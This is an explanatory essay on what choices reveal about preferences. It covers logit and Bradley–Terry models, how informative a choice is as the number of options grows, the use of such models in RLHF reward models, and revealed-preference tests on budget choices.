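# How the Number of Options Affects What a Choice Reveals About Preferences

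## What does it mean to learn a preference from a choice?

When a person picks one option over others, an observer can infer something about what the person wants. Economists draw such inferences from purchases and commutes, recommender systems from clicks, and developers of AI models from people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation: a person prefers X *to Y*. An observer who knows what a person chose but not what she rejected is therefore missing part of the evidence.

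### Four sets in one hotel booking

Suppose a traveller needs a room in Lisbon for two nights. The city's 1,400 places to stay are the *candidate pool*, meaning all the options that exist, or that a machine has generated or searched, before she is shown any. A booking site shows her 30 of them, which are the *shown set*. She scrolls past most of these and weighs three, the Harbour, the Market and the Airport, which are her *consideration set*. She then books the Harbour, which is the option chosen.

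Economists call the options a person actually chose from the *choice set*. Here it is the consideration set, because she could not have booked a hotel she never looked at. However, the site's log records only the 30 hotels on the screen and the one she booked. An analyst who treats all 30 as the choice set will wrongly conclude that she chose the Harbour over 29 other hotels instead of the two others she considered.

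In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction between the options open to a person and the options she chose from, and they note that researchers usually assume, sometimes without saying so, that the two are the same. Sometimes researchers lack the records to tell which options a person chose from. For example, a researcher who studies where students enrol may not know which colleges admitted them. In other cases the options can't be observed at all, such as which computers a shopper had heard of. If a person chooses from every available option, her choice reveals that she likes that option best. But if she has only one option to choose from, like a traveller who lands at midnight and finds a single vacancy, her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. It is hard to determine how much a learner can infer about a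 person's preferences without knowing which options she considered.

### Revealed preference

If a person takes x when she could have had y, she reveals that she prefers x to y. A learner who collects enough of these choices can infer her ranking of the options without asking her anything.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea that choices reveal preferences in 1938, together with a test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. As *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains, the axiom says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. Samuelson also wanted to define preference as choice and drop all mention of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not go that far, and the view of preferences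 as mental evaluations now seems to dominate. On that view, a choice is evidence about a preference, though it can be misleading.

Inferring a preference directly from a choice misleads fairly often, because people who face the same options twice do not always choose the same way. Suppose a traveller books the Harbour hotel in March and the Market hotel in May, with both available each time and nothing else changed. She has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, but her choices probably still reveal something about what she likes. To learn from them, a learner needs a theory that allows for inconsistent choices.

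### Utility and noise

A *random utility model* assigns each option a *utility*, a number for how much the person wants it, and adds random noise to each utility at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest total, so they pick options with higher utility more often, but not every time.

Researchers disagree about where the noise comes from. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts two explanations. In the psychological tradition of L. L. Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959), the chooser is erratic. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. For example, the traveller might book the Market because her sister lives nearby, a reason the booking site doesn't record.

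Both readings lead to the same formulas, but the estimated utilities mean different things. If the traveller is erratic, her repeated choices reveal her own utilities imprecisely. If McFadden is right, utilities estimated from many people's choices describe what the Academy calls "representative" tastes, and some of what the analyst treats as noise reflects individual people's real preferences.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) studies noise in choices that comes from a shortage of time. In its example, a person picks one of several QR codes and earns a euro for every black square in it. With no time to look, he goes by whatever catches his eye or by what he already believed, and his choice contains no information about his preferences. With unlimited time, he learns how many black squares each code has and picks the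 one with the most. With a few seconds, he can sample some squares from each code, and he will sometimes choose wrongly.

### The logit rule

To calculate anything, a learner has to assume some particular form of noise. If the noise terms are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the chance that a person picks option i from choice set S is

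P(i from S) = exp(b·u_i) / sum over j in S of exp(b·u_j)

where u_i is the utility of option i, exp is the exponential function, and b is the *precision*, a positive number inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. This is the *logit rule*. Economists also call it multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

If the Harbour has a utility of 2, the Market 1 and the Airport 0, and b is 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The traveller therefore books the Harbour with probability 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%, the Market with 24.5% and the Airport with 9.0%. Changing b but not the utilities gives the following probabilities.

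| Precision b | Harbour | Market | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of pure noise) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

As b grows without limit, the probability that the traveller books the Harbour approaches 1, and the model approaches the textbook one, in which people always maximise utility.

A higher b is better for finding the favourite from a single booking. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that noise-free choices reveal only the order of the options, not how strongly the traveller prefers one to another. A traveller who always books the Harbour over the Market may like it slightly more or vastly more, and her bookings look the same either way. Mistakes give information about the strength of her preference. If she books the Harbour in 73 of 100 choices between the two, the logarithm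 of the odds, ln(73/27), is about 1, and under the logit rule that number is b times the gap in utility. This method takes many choices, and it works only if the noise has the shape that the formula assumes.

Luce had derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, and other economists were already using logit models when McFadden, in a 1974 paper, derived one from an economic theory of how a population chooses. McFadden also tested the method by modelling individual travellers' choices to forecast the use of BART, San Francisco's new railway, before it opened. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many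 would keep taking the bus. One correct total is decent evidence that the method predicts aggregate demand, but much weaker evidence that the underlying utilities were correct.

### Pairs and rankings

With two options in the choice set, the logit rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for pairwise comparisons, that is, questions asking which of two options is better. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(b·u_i) gives

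P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(u_i − u_j)))

so only the gap between the two utilities matters. With b at 1, the traveller picks the Harbour over the Market 73% of the time and the Harbour over the Airport 88% of the time. The idea was already in use for chess. Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023), in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 scored competitors so that the chance of winning was proportional to the score. His score corresponds to exp(b·u) here.

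The model gives each hotel a single number, so it cannot represent a traveller who truly prefers the Harbour to the Market, the Market to the Airport and the Airport to the Harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* notes that a preference relation built from choices between pairs need not be transitive, so such circles can occur. A learner who fits Bradley–Terry to circular choices will treat the circle as noise.

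The *Plackett–Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best option by the logit rule, then picks the best of what remains in the same way, until one is left. Qu and colleagues describe this as breaking a ranking of k items into k − 1 choices. For the order Harbour, Market, Airport, the traveller first picks the Harbour from three options (66.5%) and then the Market from the remaining two (73.1%), so the probability of the whole order is the product, 48.6%. Econometricians sometimes call the same model the rank-ordered logit, according to *When the Universe is Too Big* (2024), while computer scientists mostly say Plackett–Luce.

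### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit rule makes a strong assumption called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which is that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. In the example, the odds of choosing the Harbour over the Market are about 2.72 to 1 both when the Airport is available (66.5 to 24.5) and when it is not (73.1 to 26.9).

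Luce also proved the converse. If a person's choices satisfy his axiom, which amounts to IIA, and each option in every pair has some chance of being chosen, then some set of utilities reproduces all her choice probabilities through the logit rule. IIA also makes the rule convenient for a learner. Choices from pairs, triples and pages of 30 all provide evidence about the same utilities, and an analyst can estimate the difference in utility between two hotels using only the people who booked one or the other. But the assumption fails in some ordinary situations, especially when two options are close substitutes, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960.

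### What stays hidden

Adding 100 to every utility in the example changes no probability, because the extra factor exp(100·b) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Choices among hotels therefore reveal differences in utility, not its absolute level. For this reason, the statistical package Stata estimates two alternative-specific intercepts instead of three when it fits McFadden's model with three alternatives.

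The size of the utility differences is also uncertain. Doubling all the utilities and halving b leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a learner can recover b times the difference in utility between two options, but cannot separate the two factors without fixing one of them by convention.

Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same bookings as utilities of −8, −9 and −10, although in the second case the traveller may loathe all three hotels. A learner can tell these cases apart if there is an *outside option* (choosing none of the options shown) and its value is known. Suppose she could stay at home, with a utility of 0, and keep b at 1. She would stay at home about 8% of the time in the first case and more than 99.9% of the time in the second. A record that includes people who left the site without booking therefore contains information that a list of completed bookings lacks, but some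 of those people may never have looked at the hotels. *When the Universe is Too Big* describes models that assume people take the outside option only when they considered nothing else.

### Counting in bits

A learner can compare how much different choices reveal by measuring the information in *bits*. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one possibility among eight takes three bits, and identifying one among N takes log₂ N bits.

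Suppose the learner knows that the three hotels have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 but has no idea which hotel has which utility. There are six possible orders, so finding the right one takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the traveller chooses without noise and books the Harbour, the learner can rule out the four orders in which another hotel comes first. A third of the orders remain, so the choice has provided log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

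When b = 1, the learner cannot rule out any preference order, because the traveller sometimes books even the worst hotel. Before the booking, the learner has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which hotel she will choose. Someone who knew her true order would still have 1.20 bits of uncertainty, because her choices are noisy. The difference, 0.38 bits, is how much one booking reveals about her order on average. With the same three hotels but less noise, at b = 3, a booking reveals 1.29 bits on average, more than three times as much.

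### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

These models now play a large role in training AI. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes its three phases. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Next they show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores responses. They usually assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first phase. The score corresponds to utility in the hotel example and has the same limit. The reward model can learn from a comparison that one answer was better than the other,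 but it can't learn from the comparison alone whether either answer was good.

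## Does a choice from many options reveal more than a choice from two?

If people always pick their favourite, a choice from many options reveals more than a choice from two. If they choose noisily, extra options make the choice more informative up to a point, then less informative. That point depends on how much better the best option is than the rest, and on how the options differ.

### Choices without noise

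A noise-free pick from K options provides log₂ K bits to a learner who has no idea beforehand which one the person likes best, just as a noise-free booking from three hotels provides log₂ 3 bits. No single pick can provide more, because it has only K possible results. The maximum is 1 bit for two options, about 10 bits for 1,000 and about 20 for a million.

A learner who already expects a particular result gets less information from a choice. If he is 90% sure that the traveller will book the Harbour over the Market, her booking gives him 0.47 bits on average, even though she makes no mistakes.

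The maximum information a choice can provide rises slowly as options are added because the evidence overlaps. A pick from 1,000 hotels shows that the chosen hotel beats each of 999 others, but this is less informative than 999 independent pairwise comparisons. A hotel that has already beaten 99 others is probably very good and has a 100 in 101 chance of beating the next one too, so that extra win adds only 0.014 bits. A full ranking of the 1,000 hotels could provide about 8,500 bits because it also shows how the losing hotels compare with one another.

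Bits measure how far a choice narrows the possibilities, but the quality of the chosen option may matter more to a learner. If the K options are drawn at random from a large pool, the best of them falls below a given percentile only if all K do. The probability of that is x^K, where x is the percentile written as a fraction, so the best option's average percentile is K/(K + 1). *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the exact version for a finite pool.

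| Options | Ceiling in bits | Average percentile of the favourite | Chance that the favourite is below the pool's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 66.7% | 25% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 85.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 4.32 | 95.2% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 99.9% | practically 0 |

The first few added options produce most of the gain. Going from two options to six raises the chosen hotel's average percentile by 19 points, and going from six to 1,000 adds only 14 more. These figures assume random draws, so they don't apply to a booking site that shows its most popular hotels first. A hotel at the 99th percentile may still be bad if most hotels in the pool are bad.

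*Set Size and Donation Behavior*, a study of charitable giving, illustrates how a choice from a small set can fail to reveal a person's favourite. Participants saw between two and 20 organisations drawn at random from a pool of 80. Among donors who saw two organisations, 36.4% gave to the cause they had rated most important, compared with 83.3% of those who saw 20. But participants with two options had only a 36.2% chance of seeing any organisation from that cause, while those with 20 had a 99.5% chance. So with two options, donors gave to their top cause about as often as participants had the chance to. With 20, nearly everyone had the chance, and about one donor in six gave to a different cause. Some of those donors may have chosen carelessly, but others may have preferred a particular organisation working on another cause.

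### Choices with noise

Now suppose that one of K hotels has a utility higher than the others by an amount a, that the others are all equal, and that the learner doesn't know which hotel is the better one. The traveller follows the logit rule with b = 1. She books the better hotel with probability

P(better hotel) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + K − 1)

and each of the others with probability 1/(exp(a) + K − 1).

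As in the earlier three-hotel example, noise reduces what the booking reveals, which is log₂ K bits minus the *entropy* of the choice probabilities (the sum of −p·log₂ p over all the options). With two hotels and a = 1, the probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. Their entropy is 0.84 bits, so the booking reveals 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits.

| Options | Ceiling in bits | Revealed if a = 1 | Revealed if a = 3 | Revealed if a = 6 |
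|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.48 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 2.00 |

When the better hotel leads by 1, a choice from three options is slightly more informative than a choice from two, but a choice from five is less informative than either. A booking from 1,000 hotels reveals almost nothing. To be nearly certain which hotel is better, the learner would need at least six or seven bookings from a pair, but nearly 7,000 from the set of 1,000.

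The amount a choice reveals peaks because adding options has opposing effects. More options mean more possibilities to rule out, which raises the maximum a choice can reveal, but they also give noise more chances to lift an ordinary hotel above the better one. Under the logit rule, each hotel gets its own draw of Gumbel noise, and the largest of n draws is on average ln n higher than a single draw. For 999 ordinary hotels, that difference is about 6.9. A lead of 1 rarely overcomes it, so the traveller books the better hotel only 0.27% of the time. With a lead of 6, she books it 29% of the time.

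A larger lead can withstand more competitors, so the peak moves to the right as a grows. Treating K as continuous and setting the derivative of the information to zero puts the peak at

K = (exp(a) − 1)² / (1 + (a − 1)·exp(a))

which is about 3 options for a lead of 1, 9 for a lead of 3 and 80 for a lead of 6. As the lead shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches 2, so for very weak preferences a pair is best. Only the product of a and b matters here. The column for a = 3 therefore also describes a hotel that leads by 1 and a traveller who chooses with a precision of 3.

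*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) describes a curve of the same shape but explains it differently. Its model, which is meant to explain how satisfied people are with their choices, assumes that a person can reliably find her favourite among up to m options. Any options beyond m go unprocessed and get equal probabilities, so information rises until the set has m options and falls afterwards. The turning point is therefore built into the model, whereas in the hotel example the peak appears even though the traveller weighs every hotel.

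The hotel example is unfavorable to large sets because every added hotel is ordinary, whereas a larger set is usually also more likely to contain something excellent. Suppose the hotels' utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, again with b = 1. The logit rule weights each hotel by the exponential of its utility, which moves the mean of the distribution up by 1 without changing its width. Even with an enormous number of hotels, the one she books is therefore on average only one standard deviation better than the typical hotel. Its average percentile is about the 76th, compared with about the 60th when she chooses from two hotels.

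The percentile of the chosen hotel keeps rising with the size of the set, but it levels off far below the noise-free 99.9%. A noisy pick from 1,000 hotels is about as good a sign of quality as a noise-free pick from three. A more careful traveller's pick, with b = 3, would reach about the 98th percentile.

All these numbers rest on the assumption that noise carries no information about preferences. If, as McFadden held, the randomness comes from what the analyst doesn't know, a traveller who books an "ordinary" hotel may have an excellent reason for it. In that case, her choice from 1,000 hotels reveals a lot about what she wants, but the learner can't tell what the reason was.

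### Asking many times

A learner who can ask many questions faces a similar problem. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies a learner who wants to find an option close to the best of n. It can show any k of them at a time, and it sees only which one the person picks. In the worst case, the number of questions it needs is proportional to

(n / ε²) · ln(1/δ)

where ε is how far below the best the learner is willing to settle for, and δ is the chance of failure it will accept. The formula does not contain k. Apart from a possible constant factor, asking about 50 options at a time is no faster than asking about two.

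A question about 50 options covers 25 times as many options as a question about two, but each question produces only one winner. If the options are about equally good, an option appears in more questions as k grows but wins a smaller share of them, so the learner collects wins for it at the same rate.

The bound also assumes that the learner can infer nothing from a pick about similar options. *Exploiting Correlation to Achieve Faster Learning Rates in Low-Rank Preference Bandits* (2022) gives this assumption as the reason subset size makes no difference. If the options' values are correlated, so that someone who likes one quiet hotel probably likes others, larger subsets can speed up learning.

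Asking for a ranking also helps. *PAC Battling Bandits* finds that a learner needs fewer questions when people rank the top m options rather than naming only the winner. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves a related result for full rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model, assuming that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Its algorithm builds each set one answer at a time, adding whichever answer most raises the set's average uncertainty about rewards. After T rankings of K options each, the expected gap in reward between the best answer and the recommended one is at most of order d/√(TK), ignoring logarithmic factors, so going from two options to eight halves the bound.

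Earlier guarantees for ranking feedback got worse as K, the number of options ranked, grew, even though a learner could always ignore part of a ranking. Lee and colleagues' guarantee does not have this problem, and their experiments on synthetic and real data also show better performance with larger K. But their bound is based on the number of questions and does not account for the time needed to answer them, and ranking eight answers takes longer than comparing two.

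A learner that is shown only the best of many options also gets little information about how the middling ones compare. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a common way to build training data for reward models. A developer generates N responses, takes the best as the winner and pairs it with either a random other response or the worst one. With a larger N, the winner and loser tend to be further apart, which makes each comparison clearer. But the winners also cluster at the top. With N = 10, only 11% of winners come from the bottom 80% of the pool, so the data contain few cases of a mediocre response beating a bad one. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when human judgements are scarce, and a smaller N when generating responses is the main constraint.

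### How spread out the options are

So far the learner has been looking for the best option, but often the goal is to learn something more general, such as how much the traveller cares about quiet. We can model this by giving each hotel a quietness score x between −1 and +1 and a utility of w·x, where w is the traveller's *taste weight* for quiet. The learner's task is to estimate w from her bookings.

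*Fisher information* measures how precisely a choice can pin down a number like w. If each choice has a Fisher information of I, then after n choices the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(n·I). Talebi (2024), in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, gives the formula for the logit rule. For a single attribute it is

I = sum over j of P_j · (x_j − x̄)²

where P_j is the probability that the person chooses option j, and x̄ is the average of the attribute weighted by those probabilities. In other words, the information is the variance of the attribute under the choice probabilities. The number of options does not appear in it directly.

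Suppose w is zero, so she books every hotel with equal probability. A pair of hotels at −1 and +1 has a variance of 1. A set of 1,000 hotels spread evenly between −1 and +1 has a variance of about 1/3, because most of them are closer to the middle than the pair is. A choice from the pair is therefore three times as informative about w as a choice from the 1,000. After 100 bookings, the standard error of w is 0.10 with the pair and 0.17 with the full set.

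The comparison reverses if she cares a lot about quiet.

| Taste weight w | Information from a pair at −1 and +1 | Information from 1,000 hotels spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At w = 3, she books the quieter hotel of the pair 99.8% of the time, so the learner soon knows that w is large but needs a very long record to tell how large. The set of 1,000 contains many hotels that are almost as quiet as the quietest. The learner can tell how much quiet matters to her from how far down the list her bookings go, so this set provides about ten times as much information as the pair.

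Talebi notes that a choice carries almost no information when almost everyone picks the same option, and that survey designers try to avoid such questions. A designer could replace the pair with a closer one. At w = 3, the best possible pair has hotels about 0.8 apart in quietness and raises the information from 0.01 to 0.05. That is still only half of what the 1,000 hotels provide, and the designer would have to know w already to choose the pair. Talebi also notes that designing questions around a wrong guess about people's tastes can produce a worse survey than assuming they have no preferences. A wide range of options gives some protection against a wrong guess, because it is likely to include close competitors whatever the person's tastes are.

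### Learning several tastes at once

When options differ in more than one way, repeated choices from a single pair also can't reveal how much weight someone puts on each attribute. Suppose the traveller also cares about price, and each hotel has a cheapness score of −1 or +1. She chooses between a quiet, expensive hotel and a noisy, cheap one, so the gap in utility is twice the difference between her two taste weights. If her weights are 2 on quiet and 1 on cheapness, the gap is 2, and she books the quiet hotel 88% of the time. A traveller with weights of 5 and 4 has the same gap and also books it 88% of the time, so the learner can't tell the two travellers apart however often it repeats the question.

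Talebi's formula covers this case too. With several attributes, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, the covariance matrix of the attributes under the choice probabilities. For a pair of options it reduces to

P₁ · P₂ · (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ

where x₁ and x₂ are now lists of attribute scores. This matrix provides information in only one direction, the direction in which the two options differ. The learner finds out how the person values that particular bundle of differences and nothing about any other trade-off. A set of K options can provide information in up to K − 1 directions.

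If the options also include a hotel that is both quiet and cheap and one that is both noisy and expensive, the traveller with weights of 2 and 1 books the quiet, cheap hotel about 86% of the time. The traveller with weights of 5 and 4 books it more than 99.9% of the time. The same learner can now tell the two travellers apart, although it may need a fair number of bookings.

A learner can get the same coverage from pairs by varying them. One question could offer a quiet, expensive hotel and a noisy, cheap one, and the next could offer a quiet, cheap hotel and a noisy, expensive one. When both weights are close to zero, these two questions give as much information as two questions that each show all four hotels. The larger set has the greatest advantage when the learner sees only one choice per person or can't choose the questions. If hotels differ in 20 ways, a learner needs at least 20 different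 pairs to learn how much each difference matters.

### What people infer from other people's choices

People often infer one another's preferences from their choices, and psychologists have compared these inferences with a statistical model's predictions. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, proposed that people work backwards from a choice using a model of how choices are made. An observer starts with beliefs about how much someone might like each item, works out how probable the observed choice would be under each possibility, and updates those beliefs by Bayes's rule. They used the logit rule as the model of choice.

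In one worked example, a candy X has a utility of either 1 or 2, and an observer initially expects 1.40 on average. If someone picks X over one other candy, the estimate rises to 1.51. If they pick it over two others, the estimate rises to 1.56. As the number of rejected candies grows, the estimate approaches 1.64, and each additional candy raises it by less.

In the first experiment, 85 undergraduates received cards showing 47 choices. In each choice, a person had picked an option that included item X. Half of the students read that the items were candies, and the other half read that they were electric shocks. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X or, for shocks, a tolerance for it. The model's ordering closely matched the students' average ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. The match is more impressive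 because the researchers did not fit the model to the students' answers.

Jern and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, under which an observer considers only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best. For candies, the rule's correlation with the students' ordering was −0.51. A person who loves X is less likely to pick it from three options than from two, so the pick from three counts as weaker evidence under this rule. The rule doesn't account for someone who doesn't love X being even less likely to pick it from three.

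The students considered more than the number of options. The card they ranked as the strongest evidence showed a choice between just two bags, in which someone took a single candy X instead of a bag of four different candies. Jern and Kemp had tested this separately in *Decision factors that support preference learning*. They described two people who each chose one candy and gave up three others. One person's rejected candies were in a single bag, and the other's were in three separate bags. Participants inferred a stronger preference in the first case, where there were fewer options, because that person could have had three candies but took one. What people give up can therefore matter more than how many options they had.

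In another experiment, Jern, Lucas and Kemp asked 30 people to compare choices that would be equally informative if everyone always picked their favourite, such as a choice made once and the same choice made several times. Participants treated the repeated choice as stronger evidence, so they apparently expect other people to sometimes pick something other than their favourite.

Other experiments suggest that people are worse intuitive statisticians than these results imply. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 10,092 US adults. The first served as a template for the rest. According to Chicago Booth, Hu's business school, participants in it read about ordering a side dish at a restaurant that offered either two or six. Some chose a dish and rated how much they liked it. Others saw someone else's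 choice and predicted how much that person would like it.

Choosers liked their dish more when they had picked it from six options rather than two, as the percentile calculation predicts. Observers consistently underestimated this effect. *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), an article from VanEpps's university, reports that observers treated a choice from two options much like a choice from six. Hu and colleagues call this *choice set size neglect*.

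The neglect seems to come from inattention rather than misunderstanding. It shrank when participants considered several set sizes at once, when the researchers described the decision as ranking rather than choosing, and when participants had to recall the number of options before making a prediction. This probably explains why the students in the card experiment did so well. They had to compare 47 choices that were all in front of them, which made the differences between the sets easy to notice, whereas people in everyday life usually see one choice at a time.

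VanEpps concludes that the fewer options someone had, the less confident an observer should be that the choice reflects a strong preference, as with a vote for one of two flawed candidates. If the options are random draws from the same pool, this rule holds for how much people like what they chose, even when choices are noisy. The chosen option's expected percentile in the pool rises with the number of options. The rule does not extend to identifying someone's single favourite, since a noisy pick from 1,000 similar options can reveal far less than a pick from two.

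The rule also depends on who decided how many options there were. *Who Likes It More?* studies what people infer from the size of a consideration set, which it defines more narrowly than usual, as the options a person likes well enough to choose. People, including marketing professionals, infer a stronger liking for each option from a smaller set. A traveller who would accept only two hotels in Lisbon seems keener on each of them than a traveller who would accept ten, though the traveller who would accept ten seems to like hotels in general more. Unlike the number of side dishes a restaurant offers, the size of this set reveals something about the person before they choose, because it depends on their own preferences.

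## What does a choice within a budget reveal?

In the examples so far, people chose one hotel or one candy from a set of separate items. A shopper who divides a sum of money between two goods chooses from infinitely many options, which range continuously from all of one good to all of the other. A learner who sees her choice can infer that she didn't want to trade even a little of either good for more of the other, which is far more informative than learning that she prefers one item to another.

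### One choice and one formula

Suppose a shopper has €10 to spend on cheese and olives, which both cost €1 a portion. A bundle (x, y) contains x portions of cheese and y portions of olives. Her *budget set* contains every bundle she can afford, which here means every bundle with x + y ≤ 10. If she buys (8, 2), she rejects (2, 8), (5, 5), (7.9, 2.1) and every other bundle in the set.

The rejected bundles closest to her choice are the most informative. Her *marginal rate of substitution* is the rate at which she would give up olives for a little more cheese. If she would give up more than one portion of olives per portion of cheese at (8, 2), she would have bought more cheese, and if she would give up less than one, she would have bought less. The rate must therefore be exactly one, the ratio of the two prices. The rate equals the price ratio at any *interior* choice (one that includes some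 of both goods), provided her willingness to trade changes smoothly from one bundle to the next.

To get from this rate to a general description of her tastes, the learner needs a formula. Suppose her utility is a·ln x + (1 − a)·ln y, where a is the weight she puts on cheese, between 0 and 1. Her marginal rate of substitution is then a·y / ((1 − a)·x). Setting it equal to the ratio of the cheese price p to the olive price q gives

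a = p·x / (p·x + q·y)

so a equals the share of her budget that she spends on cheese. Buying (8, 2) shows that a is exactly 0.8.

A choice between two bundles reveals much less. If she prefers (8, 2) to (2, 8), the learner can conclude only that a exceeds 0.5. The learner could then offer (2, 1) or (1, 8), where she prefers (2, 1) only if a exceeds 0.75. If she takes (2, 1), the next question could be (11, 10) or (10, 19.5), where the cutoff is 0.875. Each question halves the remaining range, so after seven questions it is less than 0.01 wide. A learner who had to write all the questions in advance would need 99 pairs, with cutoffs at every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99, to narrow the range to 0.01.

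This comparison assumes she chooses without noise. Utility is nearly flat around the best split, so small errors can move her choice noticeably. If she follows the logit rule along the budget line with a precision of 100, she will almost never pick (2, 8) over (8, 2), but the share she spends on cheese will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

### What the formula contributes

The utility formula 2·√x + √y also makes (8, 2) the best bundle she can afford. But the two formulas rank some other bundles differently. For example, the logarithmic formula with a = 0.8 ranks (6, 5), which would cost €11, below (8, 2), and the square-root formula ranks it above.

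Her purchase fits both formulas equally well. A learner who assumes only that she prefers more of each good can conclude that nothing in the budget set is better for her than (8, 2), and that any bundle with more of both goods is better. The bundle (6, 5) is in neither group, so this learner can't rank it against (8, 2). The exact figure of 0.8 therefore depends on the learner already assuming the logarithmic formula.

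Her choice from a second budget can test that assumption. If the price of cheese doubles, the logarithmic formula predicts that she will still spend 80% of her money on it and buy (4, 2). The square-root formula predicts that she will spend 67% on it and buy about 3.3 portions of each.

A learner who sees a shopper's choices from many budgets can learn about her preferences without fitting a formula. *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, by Choi, Fisman and colleagues, describes a method that the economist Hal Varian published in 1982. The learner picks a bundle that the shopper has never bought and works out which prices could have led her to buy it without contradicting her earlier choices. From these prices and her past purchases, the learner finds bundles that she must like at least as much and bundles that she must like no better. These two groups bound her *indifference curve* (all the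 bundles she likes exactly as much as this one). The gap between them is usually fairly narrow if the bundle lies among those she has already bought. But the bounds provide little information about the general structure of her preferences, so economists still fit formulas as well.

### Choices that contradict each other

Before estimating preferences, a learner can check whether any stable preference could explain the choices. Suppose cheese costs €1 and olives cost €2 in one week, the prices swap the next week, and a shopper spends €10 each time. In the first week she buys two units of cheese and four of olives, although four of cheese and two of olives would have cost only €8. In the second week she buys four of cheese and two of olives, although the first week's bundle would now have cost only €8. If she likes having more of both goods, no utility function fits both purchases.

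The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions. Unlike the weak axiom, it also covers chains of purchases. If the shopper reveals that she prefers A to B and B to C, then A counts as revealed preferred to C. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, define GARP as requiring that if A is revealed preferred to B, then B is not strictly directly revealed preferred to A. This means that she must never buy B when A would have cost less than she spent.

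Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite number of choices from budget sets satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. Concavity means that the function never favours extreme bundles over the mixtures between them. This result is called *Afriat's theorem*. Many functions may fit the same choices, as with the two formulas for (8, 2).

Real choices nearly always include some violations, so researchers measure how serious they are. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* is the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink to remove the violations. An index of 1 means there are none. In the example the index is 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 80% of what the shopper spent. Choi and colleagues interpret the difference between the index and 1, here 20%, as an upper bound on the share of her money that she wastes through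 inconsistency.

### Passing the test by luck

A single purchase cannot violate GARP, because a violation requires at least two choices that conflict. Whatever point on the budget line the shopper picks, some well-behaved utility function makes it the best she can afford.

Several purchases can't violate GARP either if their budget lines never cross. Suppose prices stay the same and she has €10 one week and €20 the next. In the second week she can afford what she bought in the first, but in the first week she couldn't have afforded what she buys in the second. A violation requires that she could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other, so she would pass even if she chose at random. This is a problem for studies of household spending. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh cite other economists' warning that GARP tests can be weak on annual data, because incomes grow while relative prices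 stay fairly stable.

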